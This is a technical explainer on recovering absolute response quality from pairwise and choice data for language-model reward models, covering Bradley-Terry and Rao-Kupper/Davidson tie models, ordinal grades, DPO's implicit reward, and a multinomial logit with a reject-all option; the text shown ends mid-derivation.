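# Recovering absolute response quality from pairwise and choice data

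## What pairwise comparisons reveal about a response, and what they leave out

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers. It takes a prompt ($x$), which is the text given to the language model, and one response ($y$), which is the language model's answer, and returns a single number. Developers use reward models because nobody has a formula for a helpful or truthful answer, but people can usually recognise the better of two answers when they see them side by side. Most of the data therefore come from pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator (a person or a model standing in for one) reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one. Developers then fit the scores so that the picked responses tend to score higher.

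Scores from pairwise comparisons rank the responses to a prompt but do not show whether any of them is good enough to use. An annotator who finds one wrong answer less bad than another records the same preference as an annotator who finds an excellent answer slightly better than a good one. Recovering absolute quality means giving the scores a zero that separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. Economists face the same problem, since a shopper's choice of one brand over another does not show that the shopper needed either. Much of the relevant mathematics comes from their work on choice.

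*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the usual reason for collecting comparisons despite this gap. A rater may be unable to say whether a single answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be certain which of two answers is safer or more accurate.

The language model that generates the responses is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. During training, developers use the reward model to adjust the policy so that high-scoring responses become more frequent. They also use the scores to rank candidate responses, for instance when deciding which to keep as training examples. Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model without changing the policy. The system generates N responses to a prompt and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. The same methods are now also used outside chat. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes rewards for software agents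 that come from pairwise comparisons between attempts at the same task. A fitting step turns these comparisons into scores that apply only to that task.

### From two noisy values to one formula

Ernst Zermelo published the standard model of pairwise choice in 1928 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023). In his review of the field, *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley names food technology, marketing research and sports competition as the main areas of application. There are many ways to derive the model's formula, and the most relevant here starts from a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed value plus random noise and the chooser takes the option with the highest total.

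Suppose that response $y$ to prompt $x$ has a fixed value $V(x,y)$. On a given occasion the annotator acts on

$$U(x,y) = V(x,y) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise, drawn afresh for each response, and picks the response with the larger $U$. The noise can stand for several things. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, treat it as personal bias: each annotator's verdict on a pair is fixed, and the randomness lies in which annotator happens to receive the pair. One can equally suppose that a single annotator wavers from day to day. Zhao adds ambiguity in the responses, fatigue, the wording of the instructions and differences of expertise to the list. The algebra is the same in each case.

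A formula requires a distribution for the noise, and the usual choice is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The maximum of many independent quantities tends to this distribution under fairly general conditions, much as their average tends to the normal distribution. According to Hamilton and colleagues, Thompson and Singh used this fact in 1967 to motivate the model psychologically, by treating a sensation as the strongest of many small stimuli. The noise is then Gumbel for many common kinds of stimulus.

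Take two responses with values $V_1$ and $V_2$, and write $a = e^{V_1}$ and $b = e^{V_2}$. With Gumbel noise of standard size, the chance that $U_1$ falls at or below a number $u$ is $\exp(-a e^{-u})$, and likewise $\exp(-b e^{-u})$ for $U_2$. The first response wins whenever $U_1$ lands at some $u$ and $U_2$ lands below it. Multiplying the density of $U_1$ at $u$ by the chance that $U_2$ is smaller, and adding up over every possible $u$, gives

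$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} a e^{-u}\exp(-a e^{-u})\,\exp(-b e^{-u})\,du = a\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-u}\exp\big(-(a+b)e^{-u}\big)\,du.$$

The last integrand is the derivative of $\exp(-(a+b)e^{-u})/(a+b)$, which climbs from 0 to $1/(a+b)$ as $u$ runs from minus infinity to infinity. So

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{a}{a+b} = \frac{e^{V_1}}{e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_1-V_2)}} = \sigma(V_1 - V_2).$$

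In the Bradley-Terry model, the logistic function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two responses' values into the probability that the higher-valued one is preferred. Equal values give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

The Gumbel assumption matters little. Assuming normal noise instead gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model, and Hamilton and colleagues report that in practice the two models usually fit almost identically. Under any noise distribution, the choice probability depends on the two values only through their difference, because the annotator picks the first response when $V_1 + \varepsilon_1 > V_2 + \varepsilon_2$, or equivalently when $V_1 - V_2 > \varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1$. Changing the distribution changes only the curve that links this difference to the probability.

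Training a reward model means finding scores $r(x,y)$ that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the response the annotator picked and $y_l$ the one the annotator passed over, the loss that training minimises is

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

with $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the comparisons in the data. A pair contributes 0.31 to this average when the picked response scores one point higher, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 1.31 when the picked response scores one point lower.

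The method began with tournaments, and comparisons between whole language models still resemble them. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two chatbots, 130 models shared more than 1.7 million comparisons in the data that Sun and colleagues cite, so each model had been compared thousands of times. A response in a reward-modelling dataset, however, typically appears in only one comparison, which is too few to estimate its score on its own. Developers therefore train a neural network to score responses from the text of the prompt and response, using features that tended to win in past comparisons to score new cases.

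The features that lead annotators to pick a response need not make it better. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses annotators who attend only partly to what they read and otherwise fall back on defaults, such as a liking for familiar formats or concise answers. A consistent default is compatible with the Bradley-Terry model, so the fitted scores include its effect. When the default favours the worse response and outweighs the difference in quality that annotators notice, the scores rank that response higher. A gap between two scores is therefore evidence about which response annotators will pick, but it is evidence about quality only to the extent that they choose based on quality.

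### Why the level drops out

Let $C(x)$ be any function of the prompt alone, and add it to the score of every response to that prompt. Then

$$\big[r(x,y_w) + C(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_l) + C(x)\big] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l),$$

so every predicted probability, and with it the loss, is exactly what it was before. The proof is complete. $C(x)$ can be large or small, positive or negative, and different for every prompt, and no quantity of comparisons between responses to the same prompt will favour one choice of it over another. Zhao draws the conclusion that the zero level of a reward model "is arbitrary for each prompt".

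An example shows how easily one can misread the scores. One prompt asks for a summary of a news article, and the reward model gives its two responses 2 and 1. Another asks for a proof of a difficult theorem, and the two responses get −4 and −5. The natural reading is that the summaries are decent and the proofs are hopeless. But the Bradley-Terry formula gives

$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}} = \frac{7.39}{7.39+2.72} = 0.73, \qquad \frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-4}+e^{-5}} = \frac{0.0183}{0.0183+0.0067} = 0.73.$$

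Suppose a Bradley-Terry model scores two summaries of an article 2 and 1, and two proofs of a theorem −4 and −5. The model predicts only that 73% of annotators will prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair. Adding 6 to both proof scores would make them 2 and 1, like the summaries, without changing the fit. Both proofs may be correct, with one a little more elegant, while both summaries get the article wrong and one is a little better written. Collecting judgments from ten thousand more annotators would give a more precise estimate of the 73%, and therefore of the gap of 1, but wouldn't show whether any of the responses is correct.

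A dataset with 10,000 prompts and two responses to each needs 20,000 scores. Comparing the two responses to each prompt gives information only about the 10,000 differences between their scores, so the other 10,000 numbers, one level per prompt, remain undetermined.

Statisticians fix the free level by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores to sum to zero, and *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* re-centres its scores at every fitting step because only their relative values matter afterwards. Centring is harmless for those purposes, but it doesn't recover absolute quality. If we centre each prompt separately, the summaries and the proofs both get scores of 0.5 and −0.5. Zero is then the batch average, so half of a batch of superb responses can score below it.

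A trained neural network returns a definite level for each prompt, and this level may not be pure accident, because the network uses the same weights for every prompt. If it has learned from thousands of pairs that responses with arithmetic errors tend to lose, it may well give low scores to both responses when both contain such errors. Raw scores could then track quality across prompts to some degree. But the loss neither encourages this nor corrects the scores when they fail to do so. Two networks can fit the comparisons equally well and disagree about the level of every prompt, and the comparison data would not show which network's levels are right.

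### Location and unit

The freedom to add a constant concerns the location of the scores, the place where zero sits. There is also a freedom in their unit. If the noise has size $s$ in place of the standard size, the formula becomes

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{V_1 - V_2}{s}\right),$$

a version that Sun and colleagues write out before absorbing the noise into the values. Doubling every value and doubling the noise leaves all the probabilities alone. The econometrics textbook chapter *Static Discrete Choice Models* sets the two freedoms side by side: whatever the distribution of the noise, choice probabilities stay the same when one adds a constant to the utility of every option or multiplies all utilities, noise included, by a positive number.

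Modellers fix the unit by assuming $s = 1$. A score gap of 1 then always means odds of about 2.7 to 1, but the gap depends on both the difference in value and the annotators' consistency. Suppose two responses differ in value by 1. Careful annotators with $s = 0.5$ will prefer the better one 88% of the time, and hasty annotators with $s = 2$ only 62% of the time. A reward model fitted to the careful group's choices will show a gap of 2, and one fitted to the hasty group's choices will show a gap of 0.5. Choice Modelling Academy's *The multinomial logit model* (2025), a set of teaching slides, warns for this reason that estimates from different datasets are not comparable.

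Noise in the choices also makes it possible to estimate the size of the gap. A single chooser who never wavered would reveal only a ranking. If every annotator preferred the same response, the fitted gap would grow without limit, because each increase would bring the predicted probability closer to 100%. Hamilton and colleagues exclude this case by requiring that, however the items are divided into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten some item in the other at least once. Reward-modelling data have one comparison per pair, so they never meet this condition, and the gaps stay finite largely because one network has to fit all the pairs at once.

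So the unit is partly convention and partly evidence. Someone has to choose the size of the noise, and how much the annotators agree then determines the size of each gap. One can also choose a zero, but the comparisons do not determine how far above or below it a response lies in quality. This undetermined location causes problems for anyone who wants to accept or reject responses, because adding a constant to all scores can make a positive score negative, while multiplying them by 2 cannot.

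### Which tasks need a level

Many uses of a reward model don't depend on the absolute level of its scores. Ranking the responses to one prompt requires only knowing which of any two scores higher. Sun and colleagues point out that the sizes of the gaps don't matter for this, since any transformation that preserves order gives the same ranking. Best-of-N sampling also returns the same response whatever $C(x)$ is, because $C(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt.

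Training the policy is less obvious, because the training objective contains the score itself and not a difference. Developers normally maximise the expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, with a number $\gamma$ that sets the strength of the penalty. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use the known form of the ideal solution, which is to reweight the starting policy by the exponential of the score:

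$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\gamma}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\gamma}}.$$

Adding $C(x)$ to the scores multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, $e^{C(x)/\gamma}$, which cancels. The unit of the scores does matter, because doubling the scores has the same effect as halving $\gamma$, but developers tune $\gamma$ by trial anyway. These two facts largely explain why the field has managed with comparisons for so long.

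The level is essential when a system may decline to answer. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give the example of a customer-service chatbot that should pass a query to a human agent when none of its candidate responses would satisfy the customer. Best-of-N sampling cannot do this, because it returns the top response even if all N are useless, however large N is. A cut-off on the raw score does not solve the problem either. In the example above, a cut-off at 0 would pass both summaries and block both proofs, although the annotators' judgments give no basis for doing so. Rho and Lee get their cut-off by letting annotators reject every response on offer, a choice that economists call the outside option.

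A system that generates responses one after another could save a good deal of computing by stopping at the first acceptable one. It would then have to judge whether each response is acceptable. Pairwise comparisons alone can't establish that, because a response can beat the previous four and still be unacceptable.

Passing a single score through the logistic function gives the probability that the response beats one that scores 0 on the same prompt. A score of 2 becomes 88%, but this is not the probability that the response is good, because the quality of a response that scores 0 is unspecified. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore says that a system that uses these scores to route queries or block unsafe output needs an additional calibration layer to turn them into probabilities.

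When several rewards are combined, whether a shift in one of them matters depends on how they are combined. Suppose that one reward model scores helpfulness and another harmlessness, and that response A gets 3 and 1 while response B gets 2 and 2. The scores add up to 4 for each response. If every harmlessness score for this prompt rises by 5, both totals become 9, so the responses are still tied. But in a sum, a high score for one property can make up for a failure in the other, so a developer who wants responses that are good in both respects might instead judge each response by its lower score. By that rule, B wins by 2 to 1 before the shift, but A wins by 3 to 2 after it, because A now scores 3 and 6 while B scores 2 and 7. Wang and colleagues state more generally that any non-linear transformation of the reward is sensitive to the unidentified $C(x)$.

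Scores can't be compared between prompts because the annotators never judged the values of $C(x)$. If a team averages the scores for each prompt to find where its policy performs worst, the ranking of prompts depends on those values. Comparisons between whole subjects have the same problem. If annotators have compared poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with a piece of code, then, as *ResponseRank* (2025) puts it, a comparison of utility across the two domains "is not grounded".

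## Why richer comparisons still do not supply an absolute level

A trained reward model returns a definite score for every response, although the comparisons do not determine the overall level of the scores for each prompt. That level must therefore come from how developers build and train the network.

Consider one training step on one pair, with score gap $d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$. The loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(d)$, and its slopes with respect to the two scores are

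$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(x,y_w)} = -\big(1-\sigma(d)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r(x,y_l)} = +\big(1-\sigma(d)\big).$$

The slopes are equal and opposite, so the step raises one score by as much as it lowers the other, and their midpoint does not change. If every score were a separate number, training would never change the midpoint for any prompt.

In practice one network produces all the scores. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds this network from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. The score is then $r = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$, where $h$ is a list of features that the language model computes from the text, $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ is a constant (which some designs omit). The constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the comparisons never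 change it. They also don't change the weight of a feature that has the same value for both responses in every pair. Suppose one feature marks prompts asking for a proof and its weight happens to start at −3. Every proof then starts three points below a comparable summary, and comparing proofs with proofs does not change that weight.

A weight shaped by the comparisons, such as a negative weight on arithmetic errors, carries some information about quality across prompts. But each score also includes leftover values like the −3, and training changes the features themselves, so one cannot tell from the score alone how much of it reflects quality.

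### Centering

Developers often prefer to set the average score deliberately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends subtracting from each score the average score of the policy's own responses to the same prompt, because this makes reinforcement learning more stable. It also points to a setting in TRL, a library of training code, that adds a penalty for a non-zero average to the reward model's loss. *BaseReward* (2025), which develops a reward model for text and images, bases the penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair. With a number $\lambda$ for its strength, the loss becomes

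$$L_\lambda = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big) + \lambda\,\big(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l)\big)^2\Big].$$

The developers of BaseReward tried values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.1 and left the penalty out of their default configuration.

The penalty removes the ambiguity. The first term depends only on the gap between the two scores, and the second only on their sum. If each response appears in only one pair and has its own free score, the best fit makes every pair's scores sum to zero, so a pair with gap $d$ gets scores of $d/2$ and $-d/2$. Zero then only separates the chosen response from the rejected one, even when both are useless or both are excellent.

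A real network cannot set each score freely, so the penalty can interfere with what the network has learned about errors and other general faults. Suppose the network correctly ranks two error-ridden answers, scoring them −4 and −5. The ranking term is 0.31. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the penalty is $0.01 \times 81 = 0.81$, more than twice as large. Two good answers scored 5 and 4 would incur the same penalty. Centering therefore pulls the average score for a prompt towards zero whether its answers are all bad or all good, and it may erase the little information about level that the network had learned.

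Subtracting the policy's average score also makes the zero point depend on the policy. A response with a raw score of 2 has a centered score of +2 early in training, when the policy's responses average 0, but −1 if the average later rises to 3. A developer would see no sign of this change in training, because shifting all scores for a prompt by the same amount leaves the policy update unchanged, as *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) proves for the update it studies.

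### Ties

If the zero is not in the wins and losses, perhaps annotators could supply it by giving fuller answers. The simplest enrichment is to let them declare a tie. Chatbot Arena's analysts at one time counted a tie as half a win for each side, but Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, use two older models that give ties a probability of their own. Write $a = e^{V_1}$ and $b = e^{V_2}$ as before. Rao and Kupper supposed in 1967 that a judge cannot sense a difference smaller than some threshold $\eta \ge 0$, and declares a tie when the perceived difference falls inside it. With $\nu = e^{\eta}$,

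$$P(y_1 \text{ wins}) = \frac{a}{a+\nu b}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,ab}{(a+\nu b)(\nu a+b)}.$$

The win probability is the Bradley-Terry curve moved along by the threshold, $\sigma(V_1 - V_2 - \eta)$. Davidson's model of 1970 has a different starting point. He wanted the odds of winning against losing to remain $a$ to $b$, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the chance of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. This leads to

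$$P(y_1 \text{ wins}) = \frac{a}{a+b+\nu\sqrt{ab}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{ab}}{a+b+\nu\sqrt{ab}},$$

where $\nu$ is now any positive number. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, assume that equally good responses tie half the time, which means $\nu = 3$ in the Rao-Kupper formula and $\nu = 2$ in Davidson's as written here. The outcomes are then as follows.

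| Difference in value | Model | First wins | Tie | Second wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | Rao-Kupper | 71% | 25% | 4% |
| 2 | Davidson | 53% | 39% | 7% |

Adding a constant to both values multiplies $a$ and $b$ by the same factor, which cancels in all four formulas. The first row of the table therefore applies equally to two excellent responses and two useless ones. A tie is evidence that the responses are close in value, and $\eta$ measures how close they must be for annotators to be unable to tell them apart.

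Chen and colleagues, for example, generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and the worst formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, which could come from the top of the 32 or from the bottom. They used these pairs to train a policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Standard DPO must treat one member of a tied pair as the winner, and it produced worse translations when they added tied pairs. Versions based on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas avoided that loss because they push the score gap of a tied pair towards zero, but like standard DPO, they do not move the two scores up or down together.

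How often annotators tie does not establish the absolute level of quality. Ameli and colleagues found that a single threshold $\eta$ fits Chatbot Arena badly, with errors above 10% on ties, and that letting the threshold vary with the two chatbots reduces the error about a hundredfold. A high threshold could be a sign of low quality if annotators try less hard to separate two bad answers, but they may also tie two excellent answers because either would do. A plain tie does not include the judgement needed to decide between these explanations, such as a vote that both answers are bad.

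### Graded strengths

Many annotation schemes ask how much better the preferred response is. The HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets use seven grades, from −3 (the first response is significantly worse) through 0 to +3 (significantly better). Earlier methods fitted such grades by rule of thumb. Llama 2's developers, for instance, tried subtracting a margin of 3, 2, 1 or 0 from the score gap in the loss, depending on the strength of the preference. Afsharrad and colleagues instead estimate the boundaries between grades from the data.

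Let $s = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$ be the difference between the two scores. Their model places six cut-points on the line of possible differences, $\zeta_{-3} < \zeta_{-2} < \zeta_{-1} < \zeta_1 < \zeta_2 < \zeta_3$, and gives a positive grade $k$ the probability

$$P(\text{grade } k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1} - s) - \sigma(\zeta_k - s),$$

with $\zeta_4$ equal to infinity. Suppose the cut-points lie at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 and the first response scores one point higher. The model predicts a grade of +1 from 24% of annotators, +2 from 26% and +3 from 12%. Another 20% call the responses equal and 18% prefer the second. These figures are the same whether the scores are 9 and 8 or −8 and −9.

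Afsharrad and colleagues call the cut-points "thresholds", which can be misleading here. A cut-point at 3 separates "better" from "significantly better", and a response can be significantly better than a dreadful one and still be poor. If quality has a ceiling, a large gap does imply that the losing response is well below it. But the ceiling's position on the score scale is unknown, and the winning response may be anywhere from mediocre to perfect.

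*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proposes telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response, and it treats a tie as 50%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 75% preference corresponds to a gap of $\log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10$ between the two responses' scores. One such label directly estimates this gap, which would otherwise take many yes-or-no comparisons to estimate precisely. Developers lose this information when they discard the grades. According to Liu and colleagues, the Llama 3 team collected four grades, then merged the top two and discarded the rest.

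The ordinal model needs an added constraint to fix even the unit of its scores. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every score gap in the training data lies between the right cut-points, multiplying all scores and cut-points by any number above 1 lowers the loss, so no finite best fit exists. They add a penalty on the squared cut-points to stop this growth. One of their main results is that, on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, their method made 282 ranking errors against 433 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and the average gap in the wrong direction fell from 3.83 to 0.50. The drop in the number of errors does not depend on the unit, but the drop in the average gap might, because the penalty tends to shrink the scores as well as the cut-points.

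On 448 test examples from HelpSteer2, the model predicted the exact grade of preference strength 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time. Conventional reward models with cut-points fitted afterwards reached at most 16% and 49%. But each grade describes only the difference between two responses, so even a model that predicted every grade perfectly would not show how good either response is in absolute terms.

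### Comparisons between responses to different prompts

Annotators can also compare responses to two different prompts, which Sun and colleagues recommend because it makes the labels more accurate. Annotators judge a pair more reliably when the responses differ more in value. In an example with normally distributed values, doubling the spread of the values raises the share of pairs labeled correctly from 67% to 78%. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in value than responses to the same prompt, and Sun and colleagues prove that mixing prompts therefore improves the labels on average, under fairly mild conditions on how the values vary.

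Comparisons across prompts also provide information about the difference between the prompts' levels, which ties and grades cannot. Adding $C(x_1)$ to the scores for one prompt and $C(x_2)$ to those for another changes the gap between them by $C(x_1) - C(x_2)$, so the levels no longer cancel. In the earlier example, the two summaries had scores of 2 and 1 and the two proofs had −4 and −5. If annotators compare the weaker summary with the stronger proof and split evenly, the two must have equal scores. Raising both proofs by 5, to 1 and 0, satisfies this and puts all four responses on one scale.

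A chain of 9,999 well-estimated links between 10,000 prompts leaves one undetermined level instead of 10,000, and no further comparison can determine it. Scores of 2 and 1 for the summaries and 1 and 0 for the proofs fit the judgements exactly as well if 100 is added to all four. Sun and colleagues show that the estimated reward approaches the true one "up to an additive constant". A team can use linked scores to find the prompts on which its policy does worst, but not to tell whether its responses to those prompts are good enough.

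A single unknown constant is much less of a problem than 10,000, since one response known to lie on the borderline between acceptable and unacceptable would settle it for the whole scale. This assumes that the borderline is the same for every prompt, but a vague answer may be acceptable when someone asks for a film to watch and unacceptable when someone asks for the dose of a medicine. Annotators also need to agree on what it means for a poem to be better than a piece of code. If some compare craftsmanship and others usefulness, the links mix two scales.

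### The implicit reward of direct preference optimization

DPO seems to offer a way round the problem, because it expresses the reward through probabilities, which have a definite size. It starts from the ideal policy already described, the original policy $\pi_0$ reweighted by the exponential of the reward, and writes $Z(x)$ for the denominator. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives a formula that Chen and colleagues restate:

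$$r(x,y) = \gamma \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \gamma\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss, and DPO can adjust the policy $\pi$ directly to fit the comparisons. After training, the first term, $\hat r(x,y) = \gamma\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$, serves as an implicit reward. It is zero when the tuned and original models assign the response the same probability, and positive when tuning has made the response more likely.

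The missing term $\gamma\log Z(x)$ contains the absolute level. Suppose every response to a prompt has a true reward of 5. A constant reward leaves the policy unchanged, so every implicit reward is 0 and $\gamma\log Z(x)$ is 5. If every response instead has a true reward of −5, the implicit rewards are still 0, but $\gamma\log Z(x)$ is −5.

Since the probabilities of all responses must add up to 1, tuning can make one response more likely only at the expense of others. It follows that

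$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] = -\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) \le 0,$$

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative. The original model's responses thus have an average implicit reward of zero or less on every prompt, however good they are. The implicit reward also depends on how much room there was for improvement. Let $\gamma = 0.1$, and suppose that the original model gave a correct one-word answer 90% of the time and the tuned model gives it 99% of the time. Its implicit reward is 0.01. On a different prompt, a poor answer that beat even poorer ones may have become a hundred times more likely while remaining rare, and its implicit reward is 0.46.

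### When the Bradley-Terry model is only approximate

Comparisons do not reliably recover the absolute quality of responses, and they reliably recover the gaps in quality between responses to the same prompt only if the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators exactly. Munos, Valko and colleagues prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that otherwise the estimated gaps depend on which responses the developers sampled for comparison.

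With unlimited data and a score free to take any value, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model reproduces each response's average win rate against the responses in the sample, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular one. If the model is exactly right, matching the averages also matches the individual win rates. Otherwise, the scores depend on the mix of opponents, because changing the mix changes the averages that the model is fitted to.

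Munos and colleagues give an example of preferences that no set of scores can represent. Three people rank responses A, B and C. One prefers C to A to B, another B to C to A, and the last A to B to C. Each ranking is consistent, but across the group A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. If all three responses are sampled equally often, each wins half of its comparisons and the fitted scores are equal.

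If C now makes up 80% of the sample, with A and B at 10% each, both A and B mostly meet C, so B does well and A does badly. The scores that match these averages are 0.48 for B, −0.48 for A and 0 for C. The model then predicts that B beats A 72% of the time, when in fact A beats B 67% of the time. If A makes up 80% of the sample instead, with the same people and responses, A scores 0.48 above B.

This affects any attempt to define a zero. If a developer set B as the zero point, A would score −0.96 and fail with the first sample, but score +0.48 and pass with the second. The mix of responses also changes during normal development, because teams collect new comparisons from each version of the policy. Munos and colleagues expect the old reward model to need complete relearning each time.

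They propose training a model that reads both responses and directly predicts how likely people are to prefer one over the other. With enough data, its predictions do not depend on the sampling, and it can represent a cycle such as the one among A, B and C. But it needs a second response as input, and for two equally useless responses its correct output is 50%, the same as for two equally excellent ones.

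## Letting annotators reject every response: the multinomial logit model

Ties, grades and comparisons across prompts all measure responses against other responses. If annotators can also reject every response, they judge each one against their own idea of what is good enough. Economists have long included the same option in their models of shoppers, because most people who pass a shelf of cereal buy none.

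### Luce's axiom and the good not bought

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same when more options are added. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Stata's *Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation* illustrates it with commuters who drive twice as often as they walk. If a new bus service attracts 25% of them, the property implies that 50% now drive and 25% walk, so the odds are still two to one.

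The axiom alone almost gives the whole model. Take one option as a reference, with probability $P_0$, and let $w_i$ be the fixed odds of choosing option $i$ over it, so that $P_i = w_i P_0$. Since all the probabilities add up to 1,

$$P_0 = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j w_j}, \qquad P_i = \frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j}.$$

Each option thus has a weight, the reference has weight 1, and an option's probability is its share of the total weight.

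The economist Daniel McFadden derived the same formula from a random utility model in a working paper of November 1972, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*. The earlier calculation for two responses with Gumbel noise needs only one change. The first option now wins when $U_1$ lands at some $u$ and every other option lands below it. The chance that all the others do so is $\exp(-b\,e^{-u})$, with $b$ now the sum of $e^{V_j}$ over all of them. The integral is otherwise the same, so

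$$P_i = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}.$$

This is the multinomial logit, and the Bradley-Terry model is the case with two options. The formula already existed when McFadden derived it from an economic theory of how a population chooses, which was his new contribution according to the Nobel Prize (2018) website.

The shape of the noise distribution matters more here than it did for pairs. McFadden (1976) reports in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that if the noise terms are independent and have the same distribution, only Gumbel noise (which he calls Weibull) yields Luce's formula. Normal noise gives nearly the same predictions for two options, but with three or more, the odds between two options are no longer exactly independent of the others.

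Economists who estimate demand for a product usually include an outside good, which is the option of buying none of the brands. Caltech's *Discrete-Choice Models of Demand* defines it as spending one's whole income on other things. Nevo (2000) explains in *A Practitioner's Guide to Estimation of Random-Coefficients Logit Models of Demand* that without an outside good, raising the price of every brand by the same amount would not change the quantities people buy.

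Suppose that 1,000 shoppers pass a shelf with two brands of cereal. Brand A sells to 120 of them, brand B to 60, and 820 buy neither. Set the value of buying neither to zero. The value of each brand then follows from its market share $s_j$ and the share $s_0$ of people who bought nothing:

$$V_j = \log s_j - \log s_0.$$

Brand A's average value is $\log(0.12/0.82) = -1.92$ and brand B's is −2.61. Berry (1994), in *Estimating Discrete-Choice Models of Product Differentiation*, calls this calculation of average values from shares "inverting" the market-share equation.

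If a price rise lowers both values by 1, a model that covers only the 180 buyers still predicts 120 sales of A and 60 of B, because the gap between the values has not changed. A model that includes the outside good predicts about 50 sales of A and 25 of B. The odds are still two to one, but more than half of the buyers leave. Like the model of the 180 buyers, a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons cannot detect an equal drop in the quality of both responses.

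Setting the outside good to zero is still a convention. Nevo notes that the data do not determine its average value unless one makes further assumptions or fixes the value of one brand. But this zero corresponds to something people choose, unlike a zero that comes from centering the scores. A brand with a value of zero is bought by as many people as buy nothing.

### The outside option for annotators

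In October 2025 Rho and Lee proposed a reward model that treats rejecting every response like choosing not to buy a good. An annotator sees a prompt $x$ and $J$ responses, and either picks one or rejects them all. Rejection, written $y_0$, has no text but does have a value. The annotator rejects every response when this value plus its noise term is greater than the value plus noise of each response. Because of the noise, the same annotator can be strict on one occasion and lenient on another.

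The symbol $C(x)$, which earlier stood for an arbitrary number that one could add to all the scores for a prompt, now stands for the value of rejecting. It is the rejection threshold, which a response to the prompt must clear. Rho and Lee let the threshold depend on the prompt because people tolerate different faults in different settings. The threshold is higher for a factual question that calls for precision than for a creative request where small errors do little harm.

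With independent Gumbel noise of standard size on each response and on the bar, the multinomial logit gives

$$P(y_i) = \frac{e^{V(x,y_i)}}{e^{C(x)}+\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{V(x,y_j)}}, \qquad P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{e^{C(x)}}{e^{C(x)}+\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{V(x,y_j)}}.$$

Now define the normalized reward as the response's value minus the bar,

$$R(x,y) = V(x,y) - C(x),$$

and divide the numerator and denominator of both fractions by $e^{C(x)}$. Writing $R_i$ for $R(x,y_i)$, we get

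$$P(y_i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{R_j}}, \qquad P(\text{reject all}) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{R_j}}.$$

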